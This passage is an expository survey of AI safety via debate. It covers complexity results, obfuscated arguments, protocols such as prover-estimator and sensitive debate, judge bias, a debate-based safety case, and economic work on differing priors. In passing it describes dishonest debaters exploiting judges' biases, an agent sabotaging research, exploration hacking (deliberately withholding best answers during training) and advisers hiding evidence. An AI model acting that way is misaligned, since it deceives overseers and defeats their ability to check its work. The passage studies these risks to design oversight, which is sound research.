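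The information measure of debate has the same problem. If the right answer $Y$ follows from the question, then $H(Y\mid X_0)=0$ and no transcript can carry information about it. By that measure, no debate about mathematics can help a judge. But real judges learn from proofs, so the judge's accuracy is the better measure for such questions. Computer scientists who study debate drop the assumption of logical omniscience, first for the judge and then for the debaters.

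### One path through a tree of arguments

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the power is two, a judge with a 100-bit question can take 10,000 steps, far too few to try all of the roughly $10^{30}$ strings of 100 bits.

Suppose a debate has three moves, each either left or right. Alice moves first, then Bob, then Alice again. The judge can check whether one ending is acceptable but doesn't have time to check all eight. Alice argues for "yes", which is the correct answer if she can force an acceptable ending whatever Bob does.

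| Alice's first move | Bob's reply | If Alice ends with left | If Alice ends with right |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | acceptable | unacceptable |
| left | right | unacceptable | acceptable |
| right | left | acceptable | acceptable |
| right | right | unacceptable | unacceptable |

Here "yes" is right. Alice goes left and then copies Bob's move, and the judge checks one ending out of eight.

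If the ending left, right, right is changed to unacceptable, "yes" becomes wrong, because Bob can answer either first move by going right, which leaves Alice to choose between two unacceptable endings. If Alice chose all three moves, she could still show the judge an acceptable ending, as she could in the first tree, so a single system can convince this judge whether or not it is right. When Bob makes the second move, the ending is acceptable only if "yes" is right.

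Longer debates work the same way. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right verdict after a debate of polynomial length, provided the debaters play optimally. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes playing Go perfectly with a limit on turns, and simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps.

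Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims there are seven.

1. Alice has to split her total, and says that there are four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The judge checks that four and three make seven. Bob knows that the upper half has only two, and points to it.
2. Alice says that there is one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob points to the second group.
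3. Alice says that there is one prime among 12 and 13 and one among 14 and 15. Bob points to the last pair.
4. Alice has to say which of the two is prime, and picks 15. The judge divides it by 3, and Alice loses.

A debate about the number of primes below $2^{100}$ takes 100 splits, and the judge still tests only one number. The best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take about $2^{50}$ steps, or roughly $10^{15}$.

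Alice and Bob both know from the start that the answer is six. If Alice says six, every figure she gives afterwards can be true, so Bob has no false one to point to. Her best choice is therefore six, and the judge learns the number of primes from two systems that never disagreed about it. Alice answers honestly because Bob could refute a false answer, even if he never has to. Irving and colleagues note that after training, the system can state its answer without a debate.

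This is another counterexample to premise 5, that a judge learns only from sincere, lasting disagreement. The proof that cheap talk cannot inform a judge does not apply here, because the judge can check the last step. However, the result requires optimal play, which may take an enormous amount of computation. Irving and colleagues also describe their complexity results as "analogies only".

### How little the judge has to read

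The judge in the prime-counting debate still has to follow every split. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how much of a debate a judge needs to read. Their measure, debate query complexity, is the number of bits of the question and transcript that a judge must read to reach the right verdict when the honest side plays well.

Suppose a circuit of $s$ logic gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one gate whose output does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes $\log_2 s$ bits, and then the gate's output and two inputs, which take three more. The total is

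$$\log_2 s+3.$$

For a circuit with a million gates, this is 23 bits. If the judge's own reasoning requires a long calculation, Alice can write that out too, and Bob can point to an error in it. The judge can then decide any PSPACE problem by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

No protocol can do much better. A judge who reads at most $\ell$ bits, choosing each one based on those already read, can reach fewer than $2^\ell$ different positions across all possible runs. If each of the question's $n$ bits can affect the answer, the judge must therefore read at least $\log_2 n$ bits. Choosing at random which bits to read would save at most about three bits.

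Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a question of a million bits takes around 20 queries, however complex the problem, but 20 is only the minimum when every bit matters. The upper bound depends on the size of the judge's calculation, and would be 43 queries if that calculation took a trillion gates. Each query covers a single bit, whereas a person would usually need at least a sentence and some context to make a judgement. The honest debater also needs unlimited computing power.

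### Flaws that neither debater can find

In these games Bob can always find Alice's error. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes obfuscated arguments, where he can't. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a wrong answer in which only a few steps are false. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can find the false steps.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime because it has no prime factor below some number $X$ and none above it. Bob can quickly show with a standard test that the number is not prime, so he knows that one of her two reasons is false. But he can't say which without knowing roughly where the factors are. If he could reliably answer such questions, he could find a factor by halving the search range about a thousand times, and nobody knows an efficient way to factor the number on an ordinary computer.

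Alice can make the same complaint about Bob's proof that his test is valid: it contains an error somewhere, though she doesn't know where. The judge now has two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists that it is flawed. If one step in a thousand is false, checking one step at random will find nothing wrong 99.9% of the time. A sound argument would pass every time, so the judge learns almost nothing from one check.

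Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, because Bob might convince the judge that factors are much harder to find than errors in his proof. Their main evidence about obfuscated arguments comes from debates between people about physics. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument that looked like an honest one for every physics question they studied. The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. Eventually the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support the wrong answer.

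The debaters in this example agree as fully as those who counted primes. Both know that Alice's answer is wrong, and neither knows where the flaw is. Yet this judge learns little, because Bob can't find the false step in the time he has. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have limited computing power, we can essentially trust only conclusions they can verify with it. That excludes a lot of expert knowledge. Long experience may justify an expert's 90% confidence even if the expert can't write down an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

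As an exception, they mention that random checks are enough for a robust argument, meaning one whose conclusion can be wrong only if many of its steps are wrong.

### Writing the whole argument out

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid obfuscation by making Alice write out her entire argument in steps a person could check. Bob has time to read all of it and points to a false step, and the judge asks for human judgement on that step alone. An honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

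The paper treats human judgement as a black box, which anyone can question but nobody can look inside, so the protocol needs a second debater. By Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem, a single untrusted system can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem, if the judge may ask it random questions. So for a fully specified mathematical problem, adding an opponent does not extend what the judge can decide in principle. But the theorem fails when the problem involves consulting a black box, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues use competition between debaters to compensate.

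Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) find in *How to Avoid Debate* that, even then, a single system can be enough without a second debater if wrong answers to a small share of the questions about human judgement would not change the result.

People also differ in their judgements, so Alice may have to state probabilities. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and asks Alice to review the literature. Alice leaves out one study and estimates a 75% probability that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob challenges this, the judge asks human raters about that study. Alice wins if close to 75% of them see the flaw.

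Small errors in such probabilities can add up over a long argument. The number of judgements needed therefore grows with $K^2$, where $K$ limits how much the final result can change when the human probabilities change slightly. If $K$ is constant, so is the number of judgements, but it can still be large. With $K=1$, the constants in the published protocol would require about 20 million judgements on the one disputed step, though Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not choose those constants to be practical.

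A bigger limitation is that Alice has to write out her whole argument. If she has written a large program, she must document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument a person can judge may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

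### An opponent who only gives probabilities

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) make Alice the prover and Bob the estimator, who no longer has to find the flaw. Each round of prover-estimator debate has three steps.

1. Alice splits her current claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob assigns probabilities to the sub-claims.
3. Alice picks the sub-claim that the next round will examine, and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.

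Alice's reward depends on how far off Bob was, and she earns it only if she gets the direction right. Human judgement settles the last round.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into 100 sub-claims. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. Alice will most likely pick a true one, and Bob is then off by only one percentage point, so she gains almost nothing. Bob only has to give probabilities that match his uncertainty, whereas under the earlier rules he would have had to find the false sub-claim.

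The trouble is that Bob can use the same doubts against a sound argument. If all 100 sub-claims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, Bob can still say that exactly one is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them. Each of his probabilities is off by only one point, but together they make the conclusion certainly false. To prevent this, the protocol requires Alice's argument to be stable. If each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion must change with probability at most

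$$\rho\,\varepsilon,$$

for some modest number $\rho$. When the conclusion needs all 100 sub-claims, $\rho$ is 100.

An honest Alice can win if she can find a stable argument and knows the answers to its sub-claims. If she has only a delicate argument, she will lose even though she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the protocol cannot distinguish a sound but delicate argument from an obfuscated one. The protection against a dishonest Alice does not depend on stability.

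That protection holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. Bob's strategy also has to suit Alice's, so the proof uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best reply. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, by a factor that includes $2^{3q}$ for $q$ sub-claims. That term is about a billion for ten sub-claims and about $10^{89}$ for 99. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists, because the procedure that constructs him needs the right answers at every step.

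An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error. They and Brown-Cohen then designed a protocol that avoids most of these weaknesses.

### Checking a sub-claim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a protocol in which Bob doesn't even need to estimate probabilities. The debaters and the judge agree in advance on a rule for combining sub-claims, such as a majority vote, and on a limit $\rho$. Each round then goes as follows.

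1. Alice splits her current claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If the rule applied to her answers doesn't give the conclusion she claimed, she loses.
2. Bob works out how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above $\rho$, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on the rule, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the next round.

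After a fixed number of rounds, the judge checks the last claim. If Alice's answer to it is right, she wins.

Suppose everyone agrees to accept a statistical assumption as justified if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of them are correct and support it. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 papers are bad, meaning that they are incorrect or don't support the assumption. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a $17/66$ chance of finding a bad one, which is slightly more than 1/4. If he does this 11 times, the chance that he finds no bad papers is at most about 4%.

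Now suppose Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. A single bad paper would overturn the majority, and a random check would find it only 2% of the time. Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses even if all 50 papers are good.

| Papers that Alice counts in support | Bad papers needed to overturn the majority | Chance of finding one per check | Sensitivity | Allowed if $\rho=4$? |
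|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 | yes |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 | yes |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 | yes |
| 65 | 16 | 25% | 4.1 | no |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 | no |

The general measure is fractional block sensitivity. Bob gives each sub-claim $i$ a weight $t_i\ge 0$. For every set $B$ of answers whose reversal would reverse the conclusion, the weights must satisfy

$$\sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge 1.$$

The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that meets this condition, and it equals the $\rho$ of prover-estimator debate. With 66 supporting papers, Bob gives each a weight of 1/17, for a total of $66/17\approx3.9$. He then picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her false answers would reverse it, so those answers form one of the sets $B$ and their weights add up to at least 1. Bob therefore picks one of them with probability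 at least $1/\rho$.

Whether a paper is correct may itself take a debate to settle. Suppose Alice supports each claim with 99 sub-claims, each of those with 99 more, and each of those with another 99. At the bottom there are

$$99^3=970{,}299$$

claims that a judge could check. If Alice's first claim is false, Bob has at least a 1/4 chance in each round of making her defend another false one, so a single debate catches her with probability at least $1/4^3=1/64$. About 190 debates, with one human judgement each, catch her 95% of the time. If each conclusion had needed all 99 of its sub-claims, the sensitivity would have been 99 and the method would have saved nothing. Long mathematical proofs have this form.

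Honesty is a dominant strategy in this protocol, the best choice whatever the opponent does. If Alice has a right answer and a suitable argument, she wins every time by telling the truth. If her answer is wrong, Bob almost always wins over enough debates by following the instructions. He doesn't need to study Alice's strategy first, and the guarantee covers each individual question. Li and colleagues expect training to reach this kind of equilibrium more reliably than a Stackelberg equilibrium.

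Bob, the second debater, adds very little in this protocol. He doesn't have to know which papers are bad, so he has no opinion for Alice to disagree with, and a program with the voting rule built in could replace him. The judge could do just as well by questioning Alice alone and checking random parts of her argument, as long as Alice didn't choose which parts. One system's unchecked answer would still not be enough.

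Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if human judgement is a black box. Give the judge the whole tree of claims, an honest Bob and any method of choosing what to check. If every step has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$, there are $d$ rounds and the claims at the bottom are all different, then a verdict that is right with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ requires at least

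$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,\rho^d$$

human judgements. With $\rho=4$, three rounds and 95% accuracy, that is 58. The reason is that for any method of choosing $m$ claims to check, there is a set of errors that would reverse the conclusion and that the checks hit with probability at most $m/\rho^d$.

This count includes the judgements that Bob makes or predicts for himself. If Bob had time to go through all 970,299 claims, he could find the error and the judge would need to make only one check, as in the 2023 protocol. Li and colleagues suggest two ways to get around the limit. Bob might use his ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which their protocol does not use, or a protocol might use some knowledge of how human judgement works.

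### Judges who make the same mistake every time

The protocols assume that the judge's checks are right, at least on average. Irving describes debate as a shortcut through a large computation that one could in principle carry out in full by following every branch. Debate's safety then depends on whether the full computation would be safe despite errors, and on whether training for debate produces something close to it. If people are systematically biased, even the full computation can go wrong.

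In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) models human judgement as a function that gives each question a probability distribution over answers. Asking a question repeatedly can remove random noise but not bias, so the procedure as a whole has to remain safe when some human answers are systematically wrong. The researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone would decide how much error to allow for.

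Stable arguments give some protection against the judge's errors. If 66 of 99 papers support a claim, the judge can wrongly reject 16 of them and still accept the claim. This protection shrinks as the debate gets deeper. With three levels of 99 sub-claims, each with 66 in support, wrong answers to $17^3=4{,}913$ claims at the bottom, only 0.5% of the total, can reverse the conclusion. Random errors at that rate would almost never fall in the pattern needed to reverse it, but biased errors might, especially if Alice can choose sub-claims that exploit the bias.

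*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that optimisation during training concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. Limits of up to 150 words per statement prevented this in their experiments, but they also leave a critic less room to explain a subtle error.

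UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems, notes that human biases tend to be similar across judges and over time, so adding judges may not help. It asks for a form of prover-estimator debate in which the estimator can block questions that exploit a known bias. It also warns that evidence may look independent when it is not. If 20 of the 66 papers use the same data, a single mistake about that data can remove the majority.

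### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

The theorems describe the best strategies in a game, but a trained model may not play them. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else would have to be true for a safety case based on debate to hold. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. It rests on four claims.

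1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent does not become much less honest once it is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

Theorems about debate mainly support the second claim. They assume the first, because they start with debaters who already play well. The paper calls the overall argument "not strong with current techniques".

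One threat to the first claim is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids giving its best answers so that training never reinforces them. Finding a protocol that provably prevents this is on the list of open problems. Another problem for prover-estimator debate is that training would have to find Bob's strategy without the right answers that the proof uses. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models on this protocol and did not reach the equilibrium, though larger models might do better.

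Even a perfectly trained debater needs a suitable argument, and UK AISI expects most real computations to include at least one unstable step. For example, Alice might first have to interpret an ambiguous question, and if she misinterprets it, no later evidence will help.

### Disagreement for lack of computing time

Limited computing power can also cause sincere disagreement between debaters with the same prior and the same evidence. In 2003 Robin Hanson studied "Bayesian wannabes", who want to be Bayesians with a common prior but make errors because they cannot do all the calculations. He showed that if their estimates pass some simple consistency checks, they can knowingly disagree about a question only if they also knowingly disagree about their average errors, so at least one of them must be wrong about how accurate they are. These averages do not depend on the state of the world, so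 the disagreement is not fundamentally about private evidence.

A judge can still learn from such a disagreement before the debaters have compared their work. If the errors in their calculations are independent, the two answers work like the earlier signals that were each right 70% of the time. The judge becomes more confident if the answers agree, and learns that the question needs more work if they conflict. Two copies that do exactly the same calculation make the same errors, so they always agree and the second copy gives the judge no new information.

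Debate can also help the judge find the error. Two calculations that start from the same data and end with different answers must diverge at some first step. Alice and Bob can compare their results halfway through, repeat this on whichever half contains the first divergence, and find that step among a million in about 20 rounds. The judge then checks that step. Irving and colleagues use a similar method for simulations. The method works only when each step has a definite result, and it identifies only one error. The debater who was right at that step may have made a mistake later.

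If the debaters still disagree after comparing their calculations, Hanson's result suggests that they really disagree about whose reasoning is more reliable. A record of how often each has been right on similar questions would then probably help the judge more than further argument.

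## Debaters who start from different priors

Two debaters can have the same evidence, make no mistakes and still disagree if one started out 80% confident in a claim and the other 20%. Premise 2 of the argument against debate excludes this case by assuming that the debaters share a prior. Economists have long disputed whether rational reasoners can differ in this way. The dispute matters for debate because different priors allow an open disagreement to last and can give both sides a reason to show the judge good evidence.

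### The dispute over common priors

Most economic models with private information assume a common prior. Aumann defended the assumption in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987). Leonard Savage's standard theory of rational choice derives both tastes and probabilities separately for each person, but economists let people have their own tastes and not their own probabilities. Aumann justifies this difference by arguing that probability estimates can be biased, unlike tastes. We criticise people for wishful thinking, and we ask experts how likely something is but not what we ought to enjoy. He adds that there is "no rational basis" for different probabilities among people who have always had exactly the same information.

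In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asks why economists accept that people can have different tastes but not different prior probabilities. He is not persuaded that rationality alone requires a common prior. Bayes' rule determines how to revise a probability, but not which probability to start with. Hanson replies in a blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, that calling an event unlikely is different from calling it unimportant, so people's freedom to decide what matters to them does not extend to deciding what is likely.

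Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, attacks the idea of a prior stage. The "states of the world" may be only a way to write down what people believe now, including what they believe about each other. In that case, nobody was ever at the prior stage, and it is unclear what it would mean to have agreed there. If the prior stage was real, Gul considers the model non-Bayesian and the common prior still problematic.

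Economists have partly answered the worry about meaning. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), among others, describe a common prior without any earlier stage in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*. *Almost Common Priors*, by Hellman, reviews the standard result that a common prior exists exactly when there is no bet for which it is common knowledge that everyone expects to gain. This gives the assumption a meaning in terms of present beliefs, but it does not show that rational people must satisfy it.

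Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues for common priors by asking where priors come from. He imagines each reasoner before it has a prior, with beliefs about the process that will assign one. These beliefs are its pre-prior, $q_i$. His condition of pre-rationality is that a reasoner's prior $p_i$ should be what its pre-prior becomes once it learns which priors everyone received:

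$$q_i(E\mid p_1,\dots,p_N)=p_i(E).$$

Two astronomers have the same data, but one gives an 80% probability to the universe being infinite and the other gives 80% to its being finite. Suppose the first believes that a coin toss, unconnected with the size of the universe, decided who got which prior. Learning how the coin landed should then leave the first astronomer's pre-prior that the universe is infinite unchanged. But pre-rationality requires that pre-prior to become 80% if the coin landed one way and 20% if it landed the other. So the astronomer cannot both believe that the coin decided the priors and keep the 80% prior. To keep their priors, each astronomer has to believe that their own prior is correlated with the truth, and that the other's is correlated with it only through their own. Ordinary genetics doesn't support that belief, because the same rules of inheritance apply to all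 siblings. Two debaters that knew they differed only because of random numbers used in training would be in the same position as an astronomer who believed in the coin toss.

Hanson concludes that reasoners who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same prior, though reasoners who dispute those origins can go on differing. One can also reject pre-rationality, because a reasoner that judges its prior by its origin needs another prior to do so, and every reasoner has to start somewhere. The forum post *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* takes Hanson's argument seriously but calls it "not clearly right".

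The designer of a debate doesn't have to settle whether ideal reasoners ought to have the same prior, because in practice it only matters whether the two particular systems do.

### Open disagreement that lasts

Without a common prior, the agreement theorem does not apply. Suppose A's prior for a claim is 80% and B's is 20%, both know this, and neither has private evidence. When A says "80%", B learns nothing, because B already knew that A would say so. The two can talk forever without either changing its probability, and their disagreement is common knowledge throughout.

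Shared evidence changes both debaters' odds. A's odds start at 4:1 and B's at 1:4, a factor of 16 apart. If A and B agree on what a piece of evidence means, it multiplies both odds by the same number, so they remain a factor of 16 apart.

| Strength of the shared evidence | A | B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| 9:1 for the claim | 97.3% | 69.2% | 28 |
| 100:1 for the claim | 99.8% | 96.2% | 4 |
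| 1,000:1 for the claim | 99.98% | 99.6% | 0.4 |

The gap never closes completely, but strong enough evidence makes it too small to matter.

With a common prior, two debaters' chances of winning must add up to one when those chances are common knowledge. This result also fails when their priors differ. For example, if the judge will find out the truth, A and B may each expect to win 80% of the time, and neither has any reason to reconsider on hearing the other's figure. Aumann's 1987 paper contains a zero-sum game in which the unique optimal play gives one player 1 and the other −1. If the players assign different probabilities, there is another equilibrium in which each expects to gain 3. Aumann counts this against dropping the common prior because it hides the conflict of interest that game theory is supposed to study, but the same effect can be useful in a debate.

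### Why opposed debaters can want the same test

Suppose the judge starts with a 50% probability that a claim is true. Debater A's reward is the judge's final probability that the claim is true, and debater B's reward is the judge's final probability that it is false. Someone proposes a test that gives the right result 90% of the time. A positive result would raise the judge's probability to 90%, and a negative one would lower it to 10%.

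A thinks the claim is 80% likely, so A's probability of a positive result is

$$0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=74\%.$$

On average, A therefore expects the judge to end up at

$$0.74\times0.9+0.26\times0.1\approx69\%.$$

B does the same calculation with a prior of 20% and expects the judge to end up at 31%.

| Test | Where A expects the judge to end up | Where B expects the judge to end up | Where both would expect it with a shared prior of 50% |
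|---|---|---|---|
| 60% accurate | 51% | 49% | 50% |
| 90% accurate | 69% | 31% | 50% |
| always right | 80% | 20% | 50% |

Both debaters prefer the more accurate test, although one wants the judge's probability to rise and the other wants it to fall. If they shared the judge's prior, neither would care which test the judge saw.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove a general version of this. Each party expects better information to bring the other's estimate, on average, closer to the party's own prior. When there are only two possible answers, a short calculation is enough. Let $p$ be the judge's prior, $a$ be A's prior and $q$ be the judge's posterior. The formula that earlier showed cheap talk to be useless gives the difference between the judge's average posterior when the claim is true and when it is false. Weighting those two averages by A's prior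 gives

$$\mathbb{E}_A[q]=p+(a-p)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{p(1-p)}.$$

The fraction at the end is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a decisive one. It is 0.04 for the 60% test and 0.64 for the 90% test, so A expects the judge to move 4% of the way from 50% to 80% with the first test and 64% of the way with the second.

Both parties also expect better information to reduce their disagreement on average, though some results can increase it. Suppose A is at 95% and the judge at 80%. If the 90% test comes out negative, A drops to 68% and the judge to 31%, so the gap widens from 15 points to 37. Before the test, however, A expects the gap afterwards to average 7 points, and the judge expects 11.

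Different priors can remove an ambiguity in Ravindran and Cui's model, in which debaters choose their own tests. When everyone shares a prior and each debater's reward is proportional to the probability the judge assigns to that debater's side, revealing everything and revealing nothing are both equilibria. If debater A's prior favors A's side more than the judge's prior does, revealing nothing is no longer an equilibrium, because A expects to gain by running a decisive test.

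A debate can inform the judge even when the debaters agree. Suppose the debaters are copies of one model and both give the claim a probability of 80%, while the judge gives it 50%. Both expect the 90% test to move the judge to 69% on average. A, who argues for the claim, therefore wants to run the test, and B, who argues against it, would rather avoid it. If either debater can run the test in front of the judge, A will. Premise 2 is true of the debaters in this case, but the judge still learns something because the judge doesn't share their prior.

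The same formula applies if A's 80% comes from private evidence rather than a different prior. But the judge can then draw conclusions from A's choices, which changes A's incentives. Kartik and colleagues study someone who can pay for a test of their own quality. The judge assumes that people who take the test are good on average. The weakest of them knows they are worse than the judge assumes and expects an accurate test to reveal it. More accurate tests therefore attract fewer people.

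### What this depends on

A's reward has to be a linear function of the judge's probability. Suppose instead that A only wants to win the verdict, that the judge starts at 70% for A's claim, and that the judge will pick the likelier answer. A is certain to win with the 60% test, because even a negative result leaves the judge's probability at 61%. A negative result on the 90% test lowers the judge's probability to 21%, so A expects to win only 74% of the time with that test. A therefore prefers the less accurate test, even though A believes the claim.

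When there are more than two possible answers, the theorem requires two further conditions. First, the answers can be ordered from low to high so that the ratio between the two parties' priors steadily rises or falls. Second, a higher test result always favours higher answers over lower ones.

*Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives an example that violates the condition on tests. A project's benefit may be 1, 1.5 or 2, and a politician wants a bureaucrat's estimate of it to be as high as possible.

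| Benefit | Politician's prior | Bureaucrat's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 5% | 50% |

The bureaucrat's estimate is 1.7 and the politician's is 1.1, so the politician expects full information to lower the bureaucrat's estimate to 1.1 on average. But the politician can choose a test that reveals only whether the benefit is exactly 1.5. The bureaucrat's estimate falls to 1.5 if it is and rises to 1.83 if it isn't. The politician thinks the second result is 90% likely and so expects the bureaucrat's estimate to average 1.8. The test works because the second result doesn't distinguish the best case from the worst, so it raises the bureaucrat's estimate even though the politician thinks it almost certainly means the worst case.

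When there are at least three possibilities, someone whose reward depends smoothly on the listener's estimate can find a useful test of this kind for almost every pair of priors. Different priors therefore don't guarantee full disclosure. But in a debate, the opponent could run the missing test, which distinguishes 1 from 2.

All of this assumes that everyone agrees on how likely each test result is if the claim is true and how likely it is if the claim is false. Alonso and Câmara call such an experiment "commonly understood". Suppose A and B both start at 50%, but A is sure that a test comes out positive 70% of the time when the claim is true and 30% when it is false, and B is sure of the reverse. After both see the same seven positive results and three negative ones, A is at 97% and B is at 3%.

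Lasting disagreement doesn't require such certainty. Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz have shown that if Bayesians are unsure how to interpret their evidence, and have different priors about that, their opinions may never converge, even after infinitely many shared observations. They can learn from a long series of results how often a test comes out positive, but not whether to expect that frequency from a true claim or a false one. Debaters who disagree over a benchmark score may therefore need a separate debate about what the benchmark measures.

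### Looking for evidence and hiding it

Yeon-Koo Che and Navin Kartik studied an adviser who has the same goal as the decision-maker but a different prior. According to Alonso and Câmara's summary of this line of work, differing priors make people keener to gather evidence, because each expects it to support their own view and persuade others. In the example with the judge at 50%, A would give up as much as 19 points of reward to run the 90% test, but would give up nothing if A's prior were also 50%.

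The difference also gives the adviser a reason to hide what it finds. Suppose A is at 80%, no longer cares about winning and only wants the judge to get as close to the truth as possible. A runs the 60% test in private, gets a negative result and falls to 73%. If A shows the result, the judge will fall from 50% to 40%, which A thinks is further from the truth, so A has a sincere reason to hide it. Che and Kartik found that a decision-maker can still do better with such an adviser than with a like-minded one, because the benefit of the extra effort can outweigh the harm from concealment.

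A second debater, B, can help. If B started at 20%, the same negative result lowers B's estimate to 14%, and B thinks a judge at 40% is closer to the truth than a judge at 50%. B would therefore show the evidence that A would hide. Opposed priors can thus have the same effect as opposed rewards in the earlier models of disclosure, provided that each debater can find what the other conceals.

Another remedy is to make the results public from the start. Escudé and Sinander (2019), in *Strategic Research Funding*, model a planner who decides how long to fund research while the public acts on the published findings. The planner and the public want the same outcomes but have different priors. If information is valuable to them and the planner is patient enough, the planner always provides full information. The planner cannot suppress an unwelcome finding and, before the findings arrive, expects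 them to move the public toward the planner's own view. A debate protocol could copy this by letting debaters choose which tests to run but sending every result straight to the judge.

Kartik and colleagues also apply their theorem to lying. Suppose A privately gives the claim a 50% probability, but a lie would raise the judge's probability from 50% to 70%. If the judge then sees the 60% test, A expects to keep 19 of those 20 points. If the judge sees the 90% test, A expects to keep only 8. In their model, where lying has a downside for the liar, better outside information leads to less lying. A debater who supplies strong evidence also gives the opponent less reason to exaggerate.

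### What the judge can learn from the gap

If the debaters disagree only because they started from different priors, the judge learns nothing about the claim from their disagreement. To learn from their opinions, the judge needs to know how far each debater has moved from its prior.

A judge who knows A's prior can work out from A's posterior how strongly A's evidence favours the claim. Suppose A started at 80% and now says 97.3%. A's odds have risen from 4:1 to 36:1, so A's evidence favours the claim by 9:1, and a judge who started at 50% should move to 90%. Alonso and Câmara prove more generally that, given two people's priors, one person's posterior determines the other's, whatever the experiment was.

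Suppose now that only A knows its prior, which is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. A sees a signal that is right 80% of the time and honestly announces its posterior.

| A's prior | Favourable signal | Unfavourable signal |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 50% |
| 20% | 50% | 6% |

If A says 94% or 6%, the judge can work out the signal. Half the time, though, A says 50%, and the judge stays at 50% because A could be a believer with bad news or a sceptic with good news. The judge's accuracy is 65%, compared with 80% if A's prior were known. A could fix this by describing the signal instead of giving only an opinion, as long as the judge could trust the description.

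In 2012, Rajiv Sethi and Muhamet Yildiz analysed conversations between people who don't know each other's priors. They found that some private information never comes out if the priors are independent, but all of it eventually does if they are correlated, because one person's opinion helps the listeners guess another's prior. A judge who wants to learn from debaters' stated probabilities should therefore collect their opinions on the question before the debaters see the evidence, or study their records on similar questions.

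### Priors that are almost common

Small differences in priors usually have small effects. Hellman measures the difference by looking at present beliefs. For each reasoner, he takes the set of all priors that would have led to its current posteriors. He then looks for a single probability distribution that is as close as possible to every reasoner's set. The prior distance $\delta$ is the average, over the reasoners, of the total absolute difference that remains. If it is common knowledge that A gives an event probability $a$ and B gives it $b$, then

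$$|a-b|\le\delta.$$

With $\delta=0$, this is Aumann's theorem. If A assigns 80% and B assigns 20%, and neither has private information, then $\delta$ is 0.6 and the gap between them equals the bound. For the verdict, the bound means that two debaters' openly known estimates of their own chances of winning can add up to at most $1+\delta$.

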